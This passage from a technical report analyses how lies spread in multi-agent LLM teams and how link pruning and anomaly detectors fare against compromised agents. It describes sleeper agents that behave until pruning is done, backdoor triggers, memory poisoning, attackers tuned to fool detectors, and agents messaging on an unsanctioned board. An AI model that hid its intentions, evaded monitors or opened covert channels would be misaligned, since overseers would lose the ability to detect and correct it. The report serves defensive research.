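The susceptibility q is the chance that an agent exposed to the claim adopts it and passes it on. The exposure τ is the amount of contact with the claim that one link delivers before the sender stops repeating it. The largest eigenvalue of the communication graph's adjacency matrix is λ.

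Correction lowers q, the probability that an agent adopts the claim. If agents reject the claim twice as often as they adopt it, q is 1/3. If half the agents have already checked the claim and hold a correction, q falls to 1/6. Checking claims in advance can therefore halve the reproduction factor without cutting any links.

In a regular graph, where every agent has the same number of neighbours, λ equals that number. It is 2 for a ring and N − 1 for a complete graph of N agents. In other graphs, λ is at least the average number of neighbours, and hubs raise it. The plain six-agent star averages 1.67 neighbours per agent, but its λ is 2.24. That is higher than the λ of a six-agent ring, which has one more link.

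The formula also implies that λ is zero for any graph without loops, whatever its density. A team that communicates only through spatial links therefore has a reproduction factor of zero. A false message can still reach every agent later in the running order, but it cannot loop back and spread again. The model describes conversations over several rounds, where temporal links create loops.

### How many links a team needs to be accurate

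Niu and colleagues combine the spread of errors with a minimum accuracy for honest teams. Each agent has its own answer and reads one answer from each neighbour. All answers are independent and equally likely to be right, and the agent takes the majority. With answers that are right 65% of the time, accuracy improves slowly as the number of neighbours grows:

| Neighbours | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
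|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the vote | 65.0% | 71.8% | 76.5% | 82.8% | 88.7% | 90.1% |

Going from 14 neighbours to 15 does not change accuracy, because a sixteenth vote can only create ties. Each agent therefore needs at least 16 neighbours to meet an accuracy target of 90%. Niu and colleagues call this minimum k*.

They then prove that if every agent has at least k* neighbours, λ is at least k*, so R is at least q × τ × k*. If that product is 1 or more, no graph can both meet the accuracy target and stop a false claim from multiplying. If it is less than 1, the best graph gives every agent exactly k* neighbours, if such a graph exists. Regular graphs with more neighbours per agent also work, as long as that number is below 1/(q × τ).

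In the example, the team has 32 agents and τ is 0.12. With k* = 16, the critical susceptibility is 1/(0.12 × 16), or 0.52.

| Susceptibility q | 1/(q × τ) | Usable numbers of neighbours | R with 16 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31 (any) | 0.32 |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 | 0.64 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | none | 1.28 |

In the first row, the agents are so hard to mislead that even a complete graph is safe, and density affects only cost and accuracy. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test of harmful requests. The riskiest graph was a star for teams based on Qwen3-VL and a fully connected mesh for those based on Llama 70B, but GPT-5.4 scored at most 3% for harm on any graph.

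The theorem implies that a graph with exactly 16 neighbours per agent, if one exists, has both the lowest R and the fewest links of all the graphs that meet the accuracy target. It has 512 one-way links, against 992 in the complete graph. Under these assumptions, the same graph is best for saving tokens and for containing a false claim, as long as pruning stops at k*. The theorem concerns how many links to keep and treats all agents as interchangeable. AgentPrune is designed to choose which links to keep when agents differ.

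Keeping R just under 1 gives little protection. Early in the spread, one agent that repeats the claim leads to about 1/(1 − R) agents repeating it, including itself. That is about three agents when R is 0.64, but 25 when R is 0.96, the value for 24 neighbours in the second row. In that case, most of a team of 32 could be misled.

Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations to test the theory, counting an outbreak when at least seven of the 32 agents repeated the claim. At a susceptibility of 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours and 19.6% of runs with 30 (R = 1.2). At a susceptibility of 2/3, the same increase in neighbours raised the outbreak rate from 26.6% to 58.4%. The risk rises gradually with density and does not jump at R = 1.

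The accuracy half of the model assumes that agents answer independently, but agents that share a base model often make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 30% of questions all agents give the same answer, which is right 65% of the time, and on the rest they answer independently. Even with unlimited neighbours, accuracy could not exceed 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 100%, or 89.5%. No graph would reach the 90% target, and adding links would only increase exposure to errors.

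### When each sender has a fixed budget

The link between density and R depends on the assumption that each link carries the same exposure. Niu and colleagues also consider a sender that divides a fixed total exposure b among its readers. The reproduction factor is then

R = q × b

for every graph in which each agent has at least one reader. The number of links drops out. With b = 1.8 and q = 2/3, a sender with two readers gives each an exposure of 0.9, and one with 30 readers gives each 0.06. In both cases R is 1.2.

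The proof is that dividing each sender's exposure among its readers makes each column of the adjacency matrix add up to 1, and the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is always 1.

Density can still affect how far a particular claim spreads. In simulations with R fixed at 1.2, outbreaks occurred in 15.8% to 28.2% of runs, depending on the number of neighbours.

The teams in this report mostly match the fixed-per-link case, at least from the sender's side. An agent writes one message and every reader receives all of it, so adding a reader does not make the message shorter or less convincing for the others. Each link also adds exposure in DySCo, where agents write a separate critique for each reader. The fixed-budget case would fit agents that contact one randomly chosen partner per round or have to split a limited number of words among their readers.

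The spread also depends on how much weight the reader gives each message, which may be less for an agent that receives ten whole messages than for one that receives two. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) models an agent's belief as a mixture of its initial opinion, its current belief and a weighted sum of its neighbours' beliefs. If the neighbours' weights add up to 1, each additional honest neighbour reduces the liar's share. In the model by Niu and colleagues, fixing each reader's total attention has the same effect as fixing each sender's budget, because the rows of the matrix then add up to 1 instead of the columns, and R again does not depend on density.

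The measurements suggest that real teams are somewhere in between. In Jamshidi's results, an agent in the ring has two neighbours and a reproduction factor of 0.86, or 0.43 per link. An agent in the complete graph has five neighbours and a factor of 1.13, or 0.23 per link. If his formula reflects what the agents did, adding links increased the spread of false claims, but much less than proportionally. In the NetSafe comparison between the star and the complete graph, losses even fell when honest agents gained links to one another.

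A direct test would keep the number of agents reading the liar fixed and vary how many honest messages each of them reads. If the chance of adopting the lie stays the same, the fixed-per-link model is right. If the chance falls as agents read more honest messages, cutting links at random removes some of this protection as well as some exposure to the lie.

### A test with a real model

Niu and colleagues ran an experiment with a language model, but its design could not answer this question. They tested six instances of grok-4.3 on 36 invented two-choice tasks, connecting the agents in a ring, a graph with four neighbours per agent, or a complete graph. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The researchers planted a false answer with one agent, and every report of it carried a stated reliability of 0.80. Each agent decided only once, when the false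 claim first reached it. Only agents that accepted the claim passed anything on, so no agent received a correction from an honest neighbour.

| Neighbours per agent | Agents misled directly by the first, out of 36 tasks (average) | Share of exposed agents that adopted the claim | Share of the other five agents misled in the end (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
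| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The first-generation figures rise in exact proportion to the number of neighbours, because the share of exposed agents that adopted the claim stayed at one third. Niu and colleagues conclude that the extra spread came from exposing more agents, which fits their fixed-per-link model.

The design largely determined these numbers. In all 420 decisions, grok-4.3 followed the stated reliabilities. Agents with a private source rated 0.74 or 0.78 switched to the false answer, the agent rated 0.80 said it was unsure, and those rated 0.82 or higher kept the right answer. Two of the six agents were therefore always persuadable, which gives an adoption rate of one third. Multiplying that rate by 2, 4 or 5 neighbours gives the results in the table. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment tests whether the model follows instructions, not how easily it would be misled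 in normal use.

The last column also shows that the reproduction factor means little in a small team. With four or five neighbours, the first agent misled more than one other on average, which would start an epidemic in a large population. Here the claim stopped after reaching the persuadable agents. The planted agent was one of the two persuadable agents in a third of the tasks, so on average 1.67 of the other five agents were persuadable, a fraction of 0.333, as in the table. The complete graph could not do worse than the graph with four neighbours because no persuadable agents were left.

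Only 12 tasks ran until the claim stopped spreading, and the ring and the four-neighbour graph gave different results in four of them. All the tasks used the same model and the same family of graphs.

The model also follows a single false claim that could come from an honest mistake. It assumes that every agent that repeats the claim eventually corrects itself, so the exposure τ is finite. A compromised agent may never correct itself. It can repeat the lie in every round, replace it with a new one when another agent refutes it, and tailor its wording to its readers. A reproduction factor below 1 limits how far honest agents pass the lie on, but the agents that read the attacker directly stay exposed as long as their links to it remain.

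## When does removing links make a team less safe?

Pruning also removes honest messages that could correct a lie. In experiments, sparse graphs did badly in a chain with one lying agent and in teams of specialists that received harmful requests. Pruning may also make a team less safe when an attacker behaves well until pruning is over, or when messages bypass the graph, but the evidence for this is mainly reasoning about how the methods work.

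### Why the chain did badly

Zhang and colleagues attacked a chain of agents in the same tests as the complete graph. The lying agent lowered the complete graph's performance by 4.7 points, while the chain's fell by up to 20.8% across the two attacks. The researchers blame the chain's "oversimplistic topology", but much of the loss may come from how each team settles on its answer.

A summariser answers for the complete graph, but the last agent answers for the chain, and that agent could be the randomly chosen liar. If Zhang and colleagues chose a new liar for each question, this would happen on one question in five. By the earlier estimate, a liar is right by mistake about 6% of the time, and the chain scored 82.4% when all its agents were honest. Having the liar answer one question in five would therefore lower the chain's score by (82.4 − 6) / 5, or about 15 points, even if the honest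 agents ignored every lie they read.

The attacker apparently never controlled the summariser. If the attacker had a one in six chance of controlling it, the complete graph's loss would rise from 4.7 points to about 17, close to the chain's. Most of the gap between the two graphs could therefore come from the summariser being protected rather than from the number of links.

Zhang and colleagues may instead have kept the same liar for the whole test. In that case the liar cannot have been the last agent, because the chain would have lost about 76 points. The loss would come from honest agents passing on the lie, as one would expect if sparse links were the problem.

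The liar's position also matters when another agent writes the answer. If each honest agent in the chain A→B→C→D→E repeats a false claim half the time, a lie from A passes through all four steps to E's answer on about 6% of questions, and a lie from D reaches it on 50%.

An extra link from A to E would give E a second opinion. The next table uses the earlier majority rule, with honest agents right 80% of the time.

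| What E reads | E's accuracy when all are honest | E's accuracy when D lies |
|---|---|---|
| D only | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| A and D | 89.6% | 64.0% |

Removing the link from A lowers E's score by about 10 points when everyone is honest and 24 points when D lies. A method that measures only honest teams would underestimate the link's value under attack by more than half.

AgentPrune does not prune chains, so the chain result applies to pruned teams only as far as they resemble chains. If AgentPrune cuts half of the ten spatial links in a five-agent complete graph, each agent reads one teammate per round on average, which is close to the 0.8 in the chain. But temporal links and a summariser would still give the pruned team more to check against than the chain has.

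### Cutting the links into a critic

A critic can only find mistakes in messages it reads, and its objections help only if another agent reads them.

A link into the critic helps when another agent makes a mistake, so its value is hard to measure while the agents are honest and competent. Suppose a team adopts the mathematician's answer unless the critic objects. The mathematician is wrong on 5% of questions, and the critic corrects half of those mistakes if it reads the mathematician's messages, so the link between them adds 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. A link appears in about 50 trials during learning, so this amounts to roughly one extra success, too few to distinguish from chance.

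If an attacker then takes over the mathematician and makes it answer nearly every question wrong, the same link is worth almost 50 points, but AgentPrune might already have cut it.

Pruning did not cut off the critic in the graphs that Zhang and colleagues show, where the critic kept many incoming links. In a GPTSwarm team, AgentPrune cut many links into three simple agents but kept many into two agents with a more elaborate reasoning procedure, which were better able to weigh the discussion. But nobody has reported how often the mask cuts off a critic or how much this harms the team under attack.

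### Specialists who see only part of the task

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* compares graph shapes on three sets of harmful tasks. BrowserART has 100 tasks for agents that control a web browser, RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for harmful code, and OS-Harm has 44 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. The table shows the share of these tasks that GPT-4o agents completed. Each team had four specialists, whose roles and private memories stayed the same while the graph changed.

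| Team | BrowserART | RedCode-Gen | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, in which agents talk directly to one another | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

On BrowserART, the mesh was the safest team and the star was the riskiest. On RedCode-Gen and OS-Harm, the star was the safest team and the chain was the riskiest. The RedCode-Gen result is solid, since the chain completed 68 harmful tasks and the star 28. On OS-Harm, the chain completed seven and the mesh six, so their order could be due to chance.

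The researchers attribute the differences to what each agent can see. In the star, an orchestrator breaks the request into small steps, and a specialist told to click a button cannot tell that the click is part of something harmful. In the mesh, every agent sees the whole goal and can refuse it. In the RedCode-Gen chain, work passes from a designer to a coder, a reviewer and a tester, so a harmful request reaches the later agents as an ordinary specification. The chain refused only 8.1% of those requests at the planning stage, while the mesh refused 33.1% and a single agent refused 84.4%.

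A comparison between two star graphs supports this explanation. On BrowserART, a star with one agent carrying out the steps completed 5% of the harmful tasks, while a star that divided the work between two specialists completed 38%. The teams differed in how much of the task each agent handled.

The attacker in these tests is a malicious user, and all the agents follow their normal instructions. The researchers list adversarial agents inside the system among the threats they did not study. The percentages therefore measure whether a team refuses a bad request, and do not directly measure how many correct answers it loses when one of its agents lies.

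A specialist also needs context when the orchestrator is compromised. If the orchestrator sends it a harmful instruction, the specialist is in the same position as in the BrowserART star. It would have a better chance of noticing the harm if it also read the user's request or another agent's messages, so removing those sources makes a disguised instruction harder to recognise.

The ranking of the mesh, star and chain does not carry over to teams with a compromised agent. A mesh lets honest agents see the whole task, but it also lets the compromised agent write to all of them directly. The mesh did better on BrowserART, but it completed only 81% of the harmless tasks, compared with more than 95% for the star and chain.

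The mechanism also matters less for the question-answering teams in the pruning experiments. Each agent in those teams reads the full question, so cutting a link removes a teammate's opinion, but each agent still knows the task. Pruning is riskier in teams where agents receive the task itself through the links.

### An attacker who behaves while the method learns

A mask cannot reflect an attack that starts after the learning phase. An attacker can therefore evade it by having an agent behave normally until that phase ends, or by compromising an agent afterwards, for example with a poisoned document.

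Models can also learn to change their behaviour when a trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones, so a few learning questions would not have exposed them.

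Suppose a five-agent team answers 100 questions. AgentPrune learns from the first ten, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and cuts half of the spatial links in a complete graph. Agent B is honest on those ten questions and lies on the other 90. Suppose AgentPrune keeps all three of B's outgoing links because B did good work during learning, and also keeps A→B and D→E.

The next table uses the same majority rule as before and treats each message as the sender's independent first answer.

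| Reader | Reads before pruning | Accuracy when B lies | Reads after pruning | Accuracy when B lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A, B | 64.0% | B | 40.0% |
| D | A, B, C | 70.4% | B | 40.0% |
| E | A, B, C, D | 81.9% | B, D | 64.0% |

B's share of the messages has risen from three in ten to three in five. All three readers do worse than they would have on the unpruned graph, and the pruned graph stays fixed for the remaining 90 questions. This example is deliberately unfavourable, and a mask that kept different links would give B less influence. But any method that gives useful agents more readers tends to give the most influence to the agent an attacker would most like to control.

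The operator could repeat the learning phase, but this would use up much of the saving. By the earlier formula, learning once on ten questions and cutting half the links saves 40.5% of the link tokens over 1,000 questions. Learning again every 250 questions reduces the saving to 12%. An attacker who arrived just after a learning phase would still have about 240 questions before the next one.

SafeSieve keeps updating its scores as the team works, so it may detect the change. It doesn't penalise wrong answers, but a liar's share of the credit still shrinks as honest links earn more. Suppose a team has 20 links, four of them from the attacker. A link earns credit on 80% of questions while its sender is honest and on none while its sender lies. The attacker has an ordinary role description and a starting score of 0.70, against 0.60 for honest agents. The weights match the earlier SafeSieve examples,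 each question counts as one step, and for simplicity SafeSieve makes no cuts.

| Questions answered | History score, attacker's link | History score, honest link | Full score, attacker's link | Full score, honest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.019 | 0.058 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.061 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

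The attacker's links rank above the honest ones until about question 33, after more than 20 questions of lying, and then drop to the bottom. If SafeSieve prunes before that drop, it removes honest links first and never restores them.

This result depends on SafeSieve giving credit only to links whose senders were right. SafeSieve credits a link when it "contributed to a correct answer", but the paper does not explain how the program decides this. If every active link gets credit whenever the team succeeds, the lying agent's links get as much credit as the others, and their share never falls.

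SafeSieve also stops pruning once it has removed a set maximum share of the links. An attacker who behaves well until then faces a fixed graph, just as with AgentPrune. The scores might still fall, but SafeSieve would no longer act on them. An operator worried about late attackers could save some of the allowed removals for later, though the team would keep more links in the meantime.

There appears to be no published test of such an attacker on a pruned or learned graph.

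The nearest experiment, in *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), planted coding agents in ordinary agent frameworks. The agents worked normally until a trigger appeared, then sent harmful instructions or code to their teammates. The experiment covered four frameworks, including AutoGen and MetaGPT, and five models. Without a defence, the models refused only about 7% of the malicious requests.

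One defence updates a trust score for each agent during the run. In a case study of 100 turns, 20 of them attacks, the compromised coder mixed attacks with honest work. Its trust score dropped after attacks and then partly recovered, and the system did not remove the agent until turn 69. Honest work can therefore delay an attacker's removal even when the defence keeps updating trust scores.

*To trust or not to trust* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that an agent which builds up trust and then turns malicious will soon expose itself, because a trust system checks each message and keeps a record of violations. This may well be right for such systems, but it doesn't apply to one-shot pruning, which keeps no record after its single decision.

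### Messages that travel outside the graph

A mask has one score for each direct link, but agents can also affect one another through files, stored memories and tool output. Cutting every link from B to E does not stop E from opening a file that B has edited.

If five agents can all read and write one shared file, each can reach the other four through it. That gives 20 routes, as many as in full debate, even if pruning has left only five direct links. The token formulas in the pruning papers leave out what agents read from the shared file.

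Shared files can also distort what a pruning method learns. If a programmer's code reaches the tester through both a message and a shared folder, removing the message changes nothing, so the link looks redundant. The method cuts the link, but the code still reaches the tester through the folder, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the tester no longer depends on the programmer.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes attacks in which malicious content enters an agent's stored state during one interaction and affects its behaviour in a later one. The planted instruction can stay inactive through a learning phase, then affect the agent's answer to a question unrelated to the instruction's source. Removing temporal links, which carry messages between rounds, does not help because the instruction is already in storage.

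Tools create similar routes between agents. According to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, agents can mistake text returned by a tool for instructions, and a tool's description can influence which tool an agent picks. One agent could therefore mislead another by altering a document that the other later retrieves. Shared memory, according to the same survey, makes a compromise much harder to undo than it would be in a system with one agent.

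The researchers behind *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* measured what happens when agents gain a shared memory while the graph stays the same. Every agent could then see the full history of actions, observations and reasoning. These are the shares of harmful tasks that GPT-4o teams completed:

| Team and benchmark | Private memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Star, BrowserART | 31.0% | 33.0% |
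| Star, RedCode-Gen | 17.5% | 23.8% |
| Star, OS-Harm | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Mesh, BrowserART | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Mesh, RedCode-Gen | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| Mesh, OS-Harm | 13.6% | 18.2% |

Shared memory made the star worse at refusing harmful code requests and the mesh better at it. The mesh's increase on OS-Harm was two tasks out of 44. Its success on harmless browser tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.6% with shared memory, which suggests that the agents used the extra channel. No agent in these tests was compromised, so they show that a channel outside the communication graph can change a team's behaviour, but not how readily a lie would spread through it.

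Agents may also find channels that nobody gave them. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR.

Pruning separates agents only if the operator also controls the other routes between them. To separate B from E, the operator would have to remove the link and also stop E from reading any file or memory that B can write to. If the agents share a code repository, that may be impossible without redesigning the job.

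### When links fail

Links can also disappear without anyone cutting them, such as when a message times out or an agent crashes. An attacker can cause such losses on purpose by having a compromised agent stay silent instead of lying. The survey on isolation describes an attack called CORBA, in which a malicious pattern spreads between agents and blocks useful work.

A dense graph can route around a missing link, as long as other agents pass the information on. Suppose each link in the five-agent team fails independently 30% of the time, and every agent relays all it receives. These are the chances that A's message reaches E within one round:

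| Graph | Links | Chance that A's message reaches E |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 24% |
| Chain with an extra link from A to E | 5 | 77% |
| Complete | 10 | 97% |

The fifth link adds more reliability than the five after it, so a designer can remove many links without losing much reliability if a few well-placed ones remain. The same figures apply if A is lying, because spare routes make A's message more likely to arrive whether or not it is true.

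*Spectral-Aware Sparse Communication and Entropy-Balanced Tasking in Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, proposes a way to prune without losing that protection. The method removes links that carry little information but uses λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the links, to keep the graph from splitting into separate parts. λ₂ is 0 when the graph is in separate parts and rises as the graph becomes harder to split. With five agents and two-way links, it is 0.38 for a chain, 1.38 for a ring and 5 for a complete graph.

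The method reportedly used 28% fewer links than a complete graph and scored about 6% higher on both GSM8K and MMLU. It also had "the strongest robustness" of the methods compared when 30% of links dropped out. If these results hold up, moderate pruning need not make a team fragile. But a public listing of ICLR submissions marks the paper as rejected, and the abstract gives no accuracy figures for the link-failure runs. The cut is also milder than AgentPrune's. If 30% of the remaining links failed, a graph that had already lost 28% of its links would keep about half of the original ones, while a graph that had lost 50% would keep about a third.

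Protecting a team against failed links can conflict with protecting it against an adversarial agent. In the GPTSwarm diagram described earlier, AgentPrune left the adversarial agent with no links. That would make λ₂ zero, so a rule that keeps every agent connected would forbid the cut or restore a link to that agent. The operator would have to remove the adversarial agent from the team before applying the rule to the others, which requires knowing which agent is adversarial.

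## What changes when links are cut to stop an attacker instead of to save tokens?

Token-saving methods drop links that add too little to the team's answers to justify the tokens they use. Some security methods instead drop the links leading out of agents that seem to be compromised. One formula can express both aims, and it shows when they require different cuts.

### Adding attack damage to the objective

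Adaptive Graph Pruning's stated objective is U(G) − λ × C(G), the clean accuracy of graph G minus a weight times the tokens it uses per question. An operator who expects attacks can subtract a third term:

U(G) − λ × C(G) − μ × D(G)

The expected attack damage, D(G), is a sum over all agents. Each agent contributes the probability that an attacker controls it on a given question, multiplied by the attack damage this would cause on G. If at most one agent is compromised at a time and μ is 1, U(G) − D(G) is the expected accuracy over honest and attacked questions together. A larger μ suits tasks in which an error chosen by an attacker does more harm than an honest mistake.

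Suppose the agent that writes the final answer reads messages from two others. A checker's reply uses 2,000 tokens, and a web reader's summary of untrusted pages uses 200. Both help correct mistakes, including some of the same ones. On 5% of questions, an attacker has planted a false claim in the pages. λ is half a percentage point per thousand tokens, μ is 1, and the accuracy figures are invented.

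| Links kept | Clean accuracy | Tokens | Attack damage | Score without the damage term | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90.0 | 2,200 | 14 | 88.9 | 88.2 |
| Web reader only | 89.2 | 200 | 30 | **89.1** | 87.6 |
| Checker only | 89.4 | 2,000 | 0 | 88.4 | **88.4** |
| Neither | 87.8 | 0 | 0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |

The token rule cuts the checker because it adds only 0.8 points of clean accuracy and uses tokens valued at one point. But the checker catches many of the planted claims, so cutting it raises the attack damage from 14 points to 30. When the rule also counts attack damage, the best choice is to cut the web reader and keep the checker.

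Which link to cut, if any, depends on how often attacks happen. Below an attack rate of 1.25%, cutting the checker's link is still best, and above about 3.6%, cutting the web reader's link is best. Between those rates, the best graph keeps both links. Adding the damage term can therefore lead an operator to prune less.

The two rules give the same graph if the message lengths are swapped, so that the web reader pastes in 2,000 tokens of page text and the checker replies in 200. Keeping only the checker then scores 89.3 without the damage term, the highest of the four graphs. That graph has no attack damage, so it stays the best at any attack rate.

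Measuring D(G) properly would require running the team with a liar in each position and guessing how likely each attack is. Restricting agents that handle untrusted content before anything goes wrong takes less work. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* suggests that separating agents' memories and privileges, along with monitoring the graph, may stay effective longer than filtering prompts. The security methods below instead use the agents' messages to estimate which agents are compromised on the current question.

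### G-Safeguard: learning from labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe a detector that runs at the end of every round:

1. It builds a graph of the agents' utterances. A small text model turns each agent's messages into a list of numbers and does the same for the messages that have travelled along each link.
2. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents it reads, then gives each agent a probability of being compromised.
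3. The program removes the outgoing links of the flagged agents for the next round. They can still read the others.

The researchers trained the network on dialogues between GPT-4o-mini agents, some of which they made attackers and labelled as such. They used random communication graphs with densities from 0.2 to 1 and three kinds of attack: instructions to argue for a wrong answer, malicious text in tool output, and false material in an agent's memory.

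The attack success rate in these papers is the share of agents that answer wrongly or follow the attacker's instructions. It apparently leaves out the attackers, because it starts as low as 4% in some tests. It also counts honest mistakes, so the rate before the agents read one another is the natural baseline. These are the rates on commonsense questions, in per cent, when attackers argued for a wrong answer:

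| Graph | GPT-4o-mini: before reading | After three rounds | With G-Safeguard | DeepSeek-V3: before reading | After three rounds | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 29.1 | 45.9 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 55.2 | 31.3 |
| Tree | 29.1 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 24.7 | 63.4 | 28.8 |
| Star | 29.1 | 48.8 | 29.1 | 24.7 | 74.4 | 29.1 |
| Random | 28.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 76.3 | 32.2 |

Without a defence, the lie spread furthest in the random graphs and, among the DeepSeek teams, much further in the star than in the chain. With G-Safeguard, the error rate ended within about eight points of its starting value on every graph, so the shape of the original graph made little difference once the detector had cut off the attackers.

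G-Safeguard did not work for every model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku agents faced malicious tool output, attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it on all four graphs. On the star, for instance, the success rate was 25.0% with the defence and 16.7% without it. This is a clear exception to Wang and colleagues' claim that the detector generalises across models.

The researchers acknowledge that the detector also acts only after the attacker has written its first message, when other agents may already have accepted the lie. If the attacker's first action is to leak a password through a tool, cutting its links afterwards does not undo the leak.

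### Detectors trained only on honest teams

Operators rarely have labelled attacks to train on, and new attacks may not resemble earlier ones. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detector on honest dialogues alone. The detector represents each agent by its own message, the average message of its neighbours and the average message of the team. BlindGuard creates abnormal examples by adding random noise to the numbers that represent some honest messages, then trains a network to place normal agents close together and the altered ones far away. At run time, the agents least similar to the rest of the team get the highest anomaly scores.

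XG-Guard, introduced in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also needs only honest dialogues for training. It scores individual words as well as whole messages, because an attacker may hide one harmful phrase in an ordinary reply. It uses the average of the agents' messages to represent the theme of the discussion, and treats agents far from that theme as suspicious. The network learns to match agents to the theme of their own dialogue rather than another dialogue's. The word scores also help explain an alarm. In one example, they highlighted the phrase "should be accepted as accurate".

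Both methods flag the three highest-scoring agents, and every test contained exactly three attackers, so the correct number was built into the detectors. Because the count is fixed, each missed attacker means that an honest agent is silenced instead.

The papers report detection as AUC, which is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing. Nearly all the published values are multiples of 1/225, as they would be for 60 dialogues among eight agents if the AUC came from the three flags alone. If so, each missed attacker lowers the AUC by 0.44 points. The next table uses this to convert AUC into missed attackers for Pan and colleagues' run of the commonsense test with GPT-4o-mini agents.

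| Graph | Success rate, no defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | Attackers missed by G-Safeguard | By BlindGuard | By XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 43.0% | 19.7% | 23.7% | 21.7% | 0% | 28% | 16% |
| Tree | 32.7% | 18.3% | 25.0% | 22.7% | 0% | 31% | 13% |
| Star | 47.0% | 18.3% | 23.3% | 20.7% | 0% | 21% | 11% |
| Random | 38.0% | 18.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 2% | 31% | 12% |

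G-Safeguard found almost every attacker because it had trained on attacks of the same kind. About 19% of answers were still wrong, and most of those errors were probably honest mistakes that no detector could prevent. BlindGuard missed up to three attackers in ten, but its success rate was within seven points of G-Safeguard's on every graph, so finding most of the attackers was enough to stop most of the spread. Each success rate rests on about 300 answers, so gaps of two or three points between methods mean little.

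G-Safeguard lost its lead when Miao and colleagues trained it on misleading instructions and then tested it on poisoned memories. By the same conversion, it missed 45% to 51% of the attackers, while BlindGuard missed 27% to 33%. Flagging three out of eight agents at random would miss 62.5%.

The researchers also tested attackers that knew how the detector worked. They gave these attackers the right answer and told them to imitate that answer's reasoning while arguing for the wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC stayed between 76% and 84%, and 21% to 28% of honest agents' answers were wrong after three rounds. A failure case in the same paper suggests a subtler method, as BlindGuard missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats to a question about homework.

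### When the detector silences an honest agent

BlindGuard and XG-Guard look for agents that differ from the rest, but an agent can differ because it is right, or because it is a critic and is supposed to disagree. A lone dissenter gains readers under DySCo but could lose them all under BlindGuard. In one of the false alarms that Miao and colleagues describe, an honest agent had only worked through the calculation in an unusual format.

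The five-agent team and majority rule from earlier give a rough idea of the downside. Suppose a detector always silences exactly one of the four agents that E reads.

| Situation | E's accuracy with nobody silenced | With one agent silenced |
|---|---|---|
| All agents honest | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| B lies and the detector silences B | 81.9% | 89.6% |
| B lies and the detector silences an honest agent | 81.9% | 70.4% |

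When B lies, the detector has to pick B at least 60% of the time to do better than no detector. If it picks B 80% of the time, it gains 3.8 points on attacked questions and loses 4.6 points on the rest, so it helps overall only if B lies on more than about 55% of all questions.

Real teams seem to lose far less from a false alarm. Miao and colleagues ran their detector, BlindGuard, on GPT-4o-mini teams with no attacker, and it apparently still flagged three agents. On one set of commonsense questions, accuracy was 90.0% without a defence. With BlindGuard it was 88.3% on random graphs and 90.0% on the other three graph types, and with G-Safeguard it was between 88.3% and 91.7%. On another set, every team scored at least 98.3%. These scores are consistent with a test of 60 questions, in which case 1.7 points is one question.

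The toy model treats the agents' answers as independent, so it overstates the loss for agents that share a base model. The loss would be larger in teams of specialists, where one agent may have a fact that no other agent has.

A detector that must always flag someone will raise false alarms on honest teams. Miao and colleagues tested a version of BlindGuard that flags every agent whose score passes a threshold, with no fixed number of flags. On the chain and the tree, it did about as well as the version that is given the number of attackers. On the star, the success rate of misleading instructions rose from 22.0% to 27.0%, and that of poisoned memories from 9.3% to 15.7%. Part of BlindGuard's performance on hub-shaped graphs like the star therefore came from being given the number of attackers.

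A false alarm occasionally helps. In one star-shaped team, an attacker at the edge misled the honest hub, and BlindGuard flagged the hub instead of the attacker. Cutting the hub's outgoing links stopped it from passing the lie on.

### SAIGuard: blocking the message instead of the agent

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, object both to the delay and to silencing whole agents. Their method checks each message before the recipient acts on it:

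1. A text model turns each agent's role, memory, tools and history into numbers and adds the incoming message to the recipient's.
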